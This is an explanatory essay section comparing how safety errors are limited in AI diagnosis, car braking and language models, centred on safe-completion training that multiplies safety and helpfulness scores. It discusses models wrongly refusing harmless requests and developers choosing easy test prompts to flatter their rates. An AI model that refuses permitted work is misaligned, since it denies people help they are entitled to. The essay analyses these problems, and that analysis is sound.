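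Harmful-answer and wrongful-refusal rates are rarely comparable between developers, because each developer decides what counts as harmful, writes or selects the test prompts, and usually has another language model grade the answers. A developer can lower its harmful-answer rate by testing on blatant requests that any model would refuse, and its wrongful-refusal rate by testing on easy questions. An outside benchmark avoids this problem at first, but becomes less informative once developers train on similar prompts.

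### Safe partial answers

Refusal training teaches a model to classify each request as one to answer or one to refuse. This works badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses. A question about how a disease spreads might come from a student or from someone planning an attack, and the model can't distinguish the two. A general explanation would help the student but be of little use to the attacker.

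In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI describe training that judges the answer instead of the user's presumed intention. One grader scores how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, and the training reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = safety × helpfulness

In this invented example, a request is safe to answer in general terms but not in detail:

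| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The general explanation gets the highest reward, so training makes the model more likely to give it. If the rule rewarded only refusal, training would not teach the model to give the useful answer.

OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues report that it made models substantially more helpful and also safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. They also found that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. These results are evidence that the two requirements can improve together, but they come from the developer. A helpfulness score also differs from a wrongful-refusal rate, because a model can answer every harmless question and still leave out details that a legitimate user needs.

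The product also doesn't enforce a fixed safety limit unless the grader gives every unacceptable answer a score of zero. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, and the safest alternative scores 1 and 0.4. The first earns 0.45 and the second 0.4, so training would favour the less safe answer. A developer that wants a firm limit has to build it into the safety score or enforce it outside the model.

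### Fixed limit or trade-off?

The fields differ in whether better performance can compensate for more severe errors:

| Case | Who sets the requirement | How it treats the severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy diagnosis | Manufacturer, with advice from the FDA | Fixed minimum for sensitivity |
| Mammography trial | Researchers | Fixed limit on how much worse than double reading it may be |
| Emergency braking | NHTSA | No contact in set tests; carmakers weigh the errors elsewhere |
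| Language models | Developer | Usually weighed against helpfulness in training, then measured separately |

No gain in performance can make up for failing to meet a fixed limit. If MASAI had shown a clear rise in interval cancers, the 44% saving in radiologists' work would not have made AI-supported screening non-inferior. But the limits reflect what is practical. A sensitivity target of 85% allows many misses because the alternative may be no examination. The mammography limit is set relative to double reading, which found only 73.8% of cancers in MASAI.

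Fixed limits also cover only cases that someone can specify in advance. NHTSA can require a car not to hit a mannequin at a given speed on a test track. It can't list every shadow and bend on the road, so the carmaker still has to decide how certain the system should be before it brakes. Uber made a similar decision when it chose a one-second delay, and no regulator had a test for either kind of error.

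A fixed limit is hardest to apply to language models because users can ask for almost anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Developers therefore have good reason to weigh safety against helpfulness in ordinary conversations, but less reason to do so in the few areas where an answer could contribute to mass casualties. In those areas, they could set a maximum rate of harmful answers before training and have outsiders test the model against it, using prompts the developers have never seen. They could then reduce wrongful refusals as far as the limit allows.
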